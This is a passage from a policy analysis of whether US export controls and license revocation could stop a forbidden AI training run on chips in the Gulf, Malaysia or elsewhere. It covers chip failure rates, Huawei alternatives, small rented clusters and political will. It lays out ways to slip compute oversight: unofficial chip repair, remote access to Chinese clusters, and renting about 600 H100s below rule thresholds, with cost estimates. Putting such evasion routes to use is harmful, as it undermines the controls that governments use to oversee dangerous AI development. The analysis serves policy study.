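An American company that operates the software on a cluster can lock users out. Microsoft has that power over its own cloud in G42's data centers, and Amazon would have it over the "AI Zone" it plans with Humain. No American company has that power over Humain's own Nvidia clusters. Chavez warns that, without clear legal arrangements, a host's sovereignty over the hardware on its soil may eventually override American influence.

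Hardware faults would wear the cluster down slowly. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected stops during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, and errors in the chips' memory caused another 72. If all 220 had required a new chip, the cluster would have lost 1.3 percent of its chips in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year. The true loss was probably lower, since a restart fixes many faults. Even at the 9 percent rate, a cluster of 35,000 chips would lose about 780 in ninety days. An operator with that many spares could replace them and finish the run.

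Unofficial repair is possible. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies repaired Nvidia chips that Washington had banned from China, and that one fixed up to 500 a month. A Gulf operator could hire such a company or take parts from broken machines. Older software would also keep working, though it would miss later security fixes and improvements.

Revoking a license therefore has its main effect years later. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat of refusing future licenses Washington's strongest tool, because owners must replace AI chips every three to five years. That threat should deter a host that wants a lasting AI industry, but it is much weaker against a host that cares only about one run, since a three-month run takes up a small part of a chip's life.

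A cluster cut off from new chips would also become more useful in one respect, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, says that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. After *y* years, a cluster's output in 2026 terms is therefore

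starting output × (share of chips still working) × 2^(12*y*/8).

The table applies this to the 35,000 GB300s, with 9 percent of the chips failing each year and no replacements.

| Years after the cutoff | Chips still working | Ninety days of training, in 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 31,900 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 29,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 26,400 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ |

By the third year, the cluster could train a model as capable as one from a 2026 frontier run of roughly 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. This assumes that the trend continues and that new methods reach the host, which they might not if the leading developers keep them secret. The frontier would have moved much further by then. Cutting off chips would therefore work well to keep the host behind American companies, but it might delay the building of a model as dangerous as those of 2026 by only two or three years.

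### A host turns to Chinese chips

A host that feared losing American chips could look to Huawei, whose Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. China does not regulate chip exports tightly, as CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* points out, so Beijing might readily consent, but getting enough chips has been difficult.

In May 2025 the Trump administration warned that using the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's leading chip, could violate American export rules anywhere in the world, arguing that Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology. Soon afterward, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said in a speech that a national AI program would run on Ascend chips (Fortune, 2025). David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, publicized the speech the next day as a reason to repeal the Diffusion Rule. Teo's office later withdrew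 her remarks about Huawei, and the company said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

Two months later Huawei was offering its older 910B to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The Jerusalem Post, citing Bloomberg, reported that Huawei offered only a few thousand chips, that nobody had signed a deal, and that Emirati buyers had shown no interest. A 910B performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 3,000 of them running at 35 percent efficiency could do about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in ninety days. That would exceed the limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues but be nearly a thousand times smaller than a frontier run.

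Huawei did not have enough of its newer 910C chips to export, so it also offered remote access to a system in China that used them, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Looks to Sell Ascend 910B* (2025). A developer that accepted would train in China without involving the host country.

By September 2026 Malaysia was again leaning toward Huawei. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reports that the government was seriously considering the 910C for a 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million) project to give the country more control over its data. It would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. A person familiar with the discussions said the government saw the decision as purely commercial. Malaysia does not seem to have announced a decision since. Under the November rule, Malaysian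 companies now need a license for Nvidia's chips, which makes Huawei more attractive but also gives the government more to lose by angering the officials who grant the licenses.

Patrick (2026) reports in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* that Huawei is also bidding for a government data center in Egypt, and that its cloud chief for Latin America said in June it was considering bringing Ascend chips to that region. That could matter for Brazil. The UAE seems least likely to switch from American technology. Its ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says in The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) that "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying."

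Supply remains the main limit. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion. He said it sends limited volumes to some countries with especially strong demand but did not name them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

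Huawei's AI chips are in short supply. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, half as many as an H100, so the target equals about 375,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that one DayOne campus in Johor has 584,000. Huawei makes other AI chips too, but a host that wanted a large cluster would have to compete with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for Huawei's chips.

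Chinese chips are also harder to train on than Nvidia's. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for this. A Malaysian or Saudi team training on Chinese chips would have to solve problems that the best Chinese teams have mostly avoided so far.

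Huawei's chips are getting faster. The Ascend 960DT, due in 2027, should perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, about as many as Nvidia's H200 of 2023. Tom's Hardware lists the H200 at 4 × 10¹⁵, but Nvidia's figure assumes that the chip skips calculations with zeros. The H200 is no faster on 8-bit numbers than the H100 of 2022, so Huawei would still be more than four years behind on the speed of a single chip. It could make up some of the difference by linking more chips and using more electricity.

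A host that moved early would therefore get a small cluster in perhaps a year or two. Washington could not switch it off, but it could threaten the host's supply of Nvidia chips. Such a threat worked within days in 2025, when Malaysia had only made an announcement. It would have less effect once the host had bought and installed the Huawei chips. Beijing and Huawei would control further supplies, and nobody outside China can say how they would treat a host that used the chips for a training run that several governments had forbidden.

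### The work fits on a few hundred chips

Some restricted work would not need a host government's help. A cluster of 600 H100s uses less than a megawatt and stays below the November rule's threshold of roughly 750 chips, which applies only to customers from China and other embargoed countries. At the $1.30 an hour per chip mentioned earlier, renting it for ninety days would cost about $1.7 million. The developer would need only the operator's consent, and the operator would probably not ask what the developer was computing.

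In ninety days such a cluster could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice the limit in the treaty draft. Its 75 servers could also run 75 copies of K2-Horizon's flagship model, each working on several problems at once. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 375 gigabytes, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. The copies could be enough for a modest program of automated research, in which they propose changes to a training method and test them on small models.

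But a developer who found a better method through small experiments would still need a big cluster to train a powerful successor, and results from small models sometimes fail at larger scale. The large run would be easier to find. A ban that covered it and required developers to record where their methods came from might catch work that began on a rented cluster of a few hundred chips. The developer might also sell the method to a company that would use it legally.

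Small clusters will be able to train more capable models over time. Today, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100s for ninety days. If the compute needed for the same capability keeps halving every eight months, as Egan describes, a developer could train an equally capable model on about 4,000 H100s after two years and about 500 after four. The halving rate comes from past years and could easily change, but even at half that speed, the number would fall to about 4,000 in four years.

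Nobody has proposed a practical way to control chips abroad in such small numbers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept that even tens of thousands of chips would be enough for some worrying uses, such as modeling nuclear weapons and sophisticated intelligence analysis, but they think limiting exports at that level is impractical because customers can rent large clusters remotely. A cluster of a few hundred chips could be in Riyadh, Frankfurt or Texas, so stricter terms for the Gulf would hardly affect it.

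The police in the country where the staff live, the cloud operator, and the American company whose model the developer uses over a network are best placed to stop it. Each could act within hours of finding out, but the chance that any of them would find out is unknown. The amount of useful automated research that a few hundred chips can do is also unknown.

### Whether the Gulf deals weaken American control

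Most published assessments of the Gulf chip deals are about whether China will get the chips or whether the Gulf states will overtake American companies. They contain little about a training run that Washington has forbidden, but their arguments about American influence also apply to such a run.

Supporters expect the deals to tie the Gulf states to American technology. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can supply the best chips in large numbers, while Chinese firms face limits on both volume and quality. It suggests that Washington can therefore ask the Gulf states to restrict investment in Chinese chip and AI companies and to replace Chinese cloud services in government systems. Soliman sees the approvals for G42 and Humain as a model that could be repeated with countries in the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia, which would adopt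 American security standards along with the chips.

Egan supports selling chips abroad but would keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies. She would offer partners below-frontier amounts of compute, with safeguards to prevent the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the American lead. Under her approach, a very large Emirati cluster would be a mistake even if no chips reached China. New Lines Institute puts more trust in monitoring. It recommends making chip trackers a formal part of agreements with the UAE, and notes that the country's own export controls are unique in the region. Trackers would reveal that a chip had been moved to China, but not what a chip in Abu Dhabi was training.

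Critics say Washington gave up too much control. Just Security argues that the July rule lets G42 buy millions of chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments, and that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. It also objects that the rule removed limits on Chinese customers' remote access, but that objection has been much weaker since November, because the new rule on remote access also applies to G42.

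Chavez thinks the deals could serve American interests if Washington supervised them properly, but he describes two ways control can weaken. In the first, which he calls drift, an operator might start with 100,000 licensed chips and add a few thousand at a time, along with more power and another building, until the site is far larger than the one officials reviewed. He also warns that revoking a license is politically difficult and expensive, and usually happens after the damage is done. CSIS adds that American companies can supply the technology in a host country while its government still decides how people use it.

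The two sides agree that American leverage comes mainly from the next shipment of chips, but they disagree about whether that is enough. In 2024 and 2025, G42 gave up its Chinese investments and Malaysia withdrew its Huawei announcement when Washington objected, which partly supports the optimists. But both wanted chips they did not yet have. A forbidden run on chips already delivered would test the critics' worry more directly, and no host has yet had both the reason and the hardware to try one.

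### Whether Washington would choose to act

A government that can stop a training run may still choose not to. On September 29, 2026, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He could change his mind after a serious accident. Otherwise, a ban on automated training would need enough Republican votes to override his veto.

If Congress overrode a veto, BIS, the State Department and the Justice Department would have to enforce a law that their own president had opposed. They could interpret its reach abroad narrowly, investigate slowly or grant exceptions. The long tolerance of Chinese rentals in Southeast Asia and the late blacklisting of Megaspeed show how much such choices matter. A Democratic Congress could hold hearings and withhold funding, but it could not revoke G42's approval without passing another law.

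Gulf money could also weaken Washington's resolve. Gulf funds own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Chavez warns that foreign capital could change American policy and export decisions. EnterpriseAM suggests that Washington may use G42's April deadline as a bargaining chip over the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. If so, the deadline might pass without Washington making any demands about what G42 trains.

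Political will can also return. According to Just Security, the UAE's new status may be vulnerable if leadership in Washington changes. But the next president takes office in January 2029. A chip that reached Abu Dhabi in the summer of 2026 would then be about two and a half years old, with at least six months and perhaps more than two years of useful life left.
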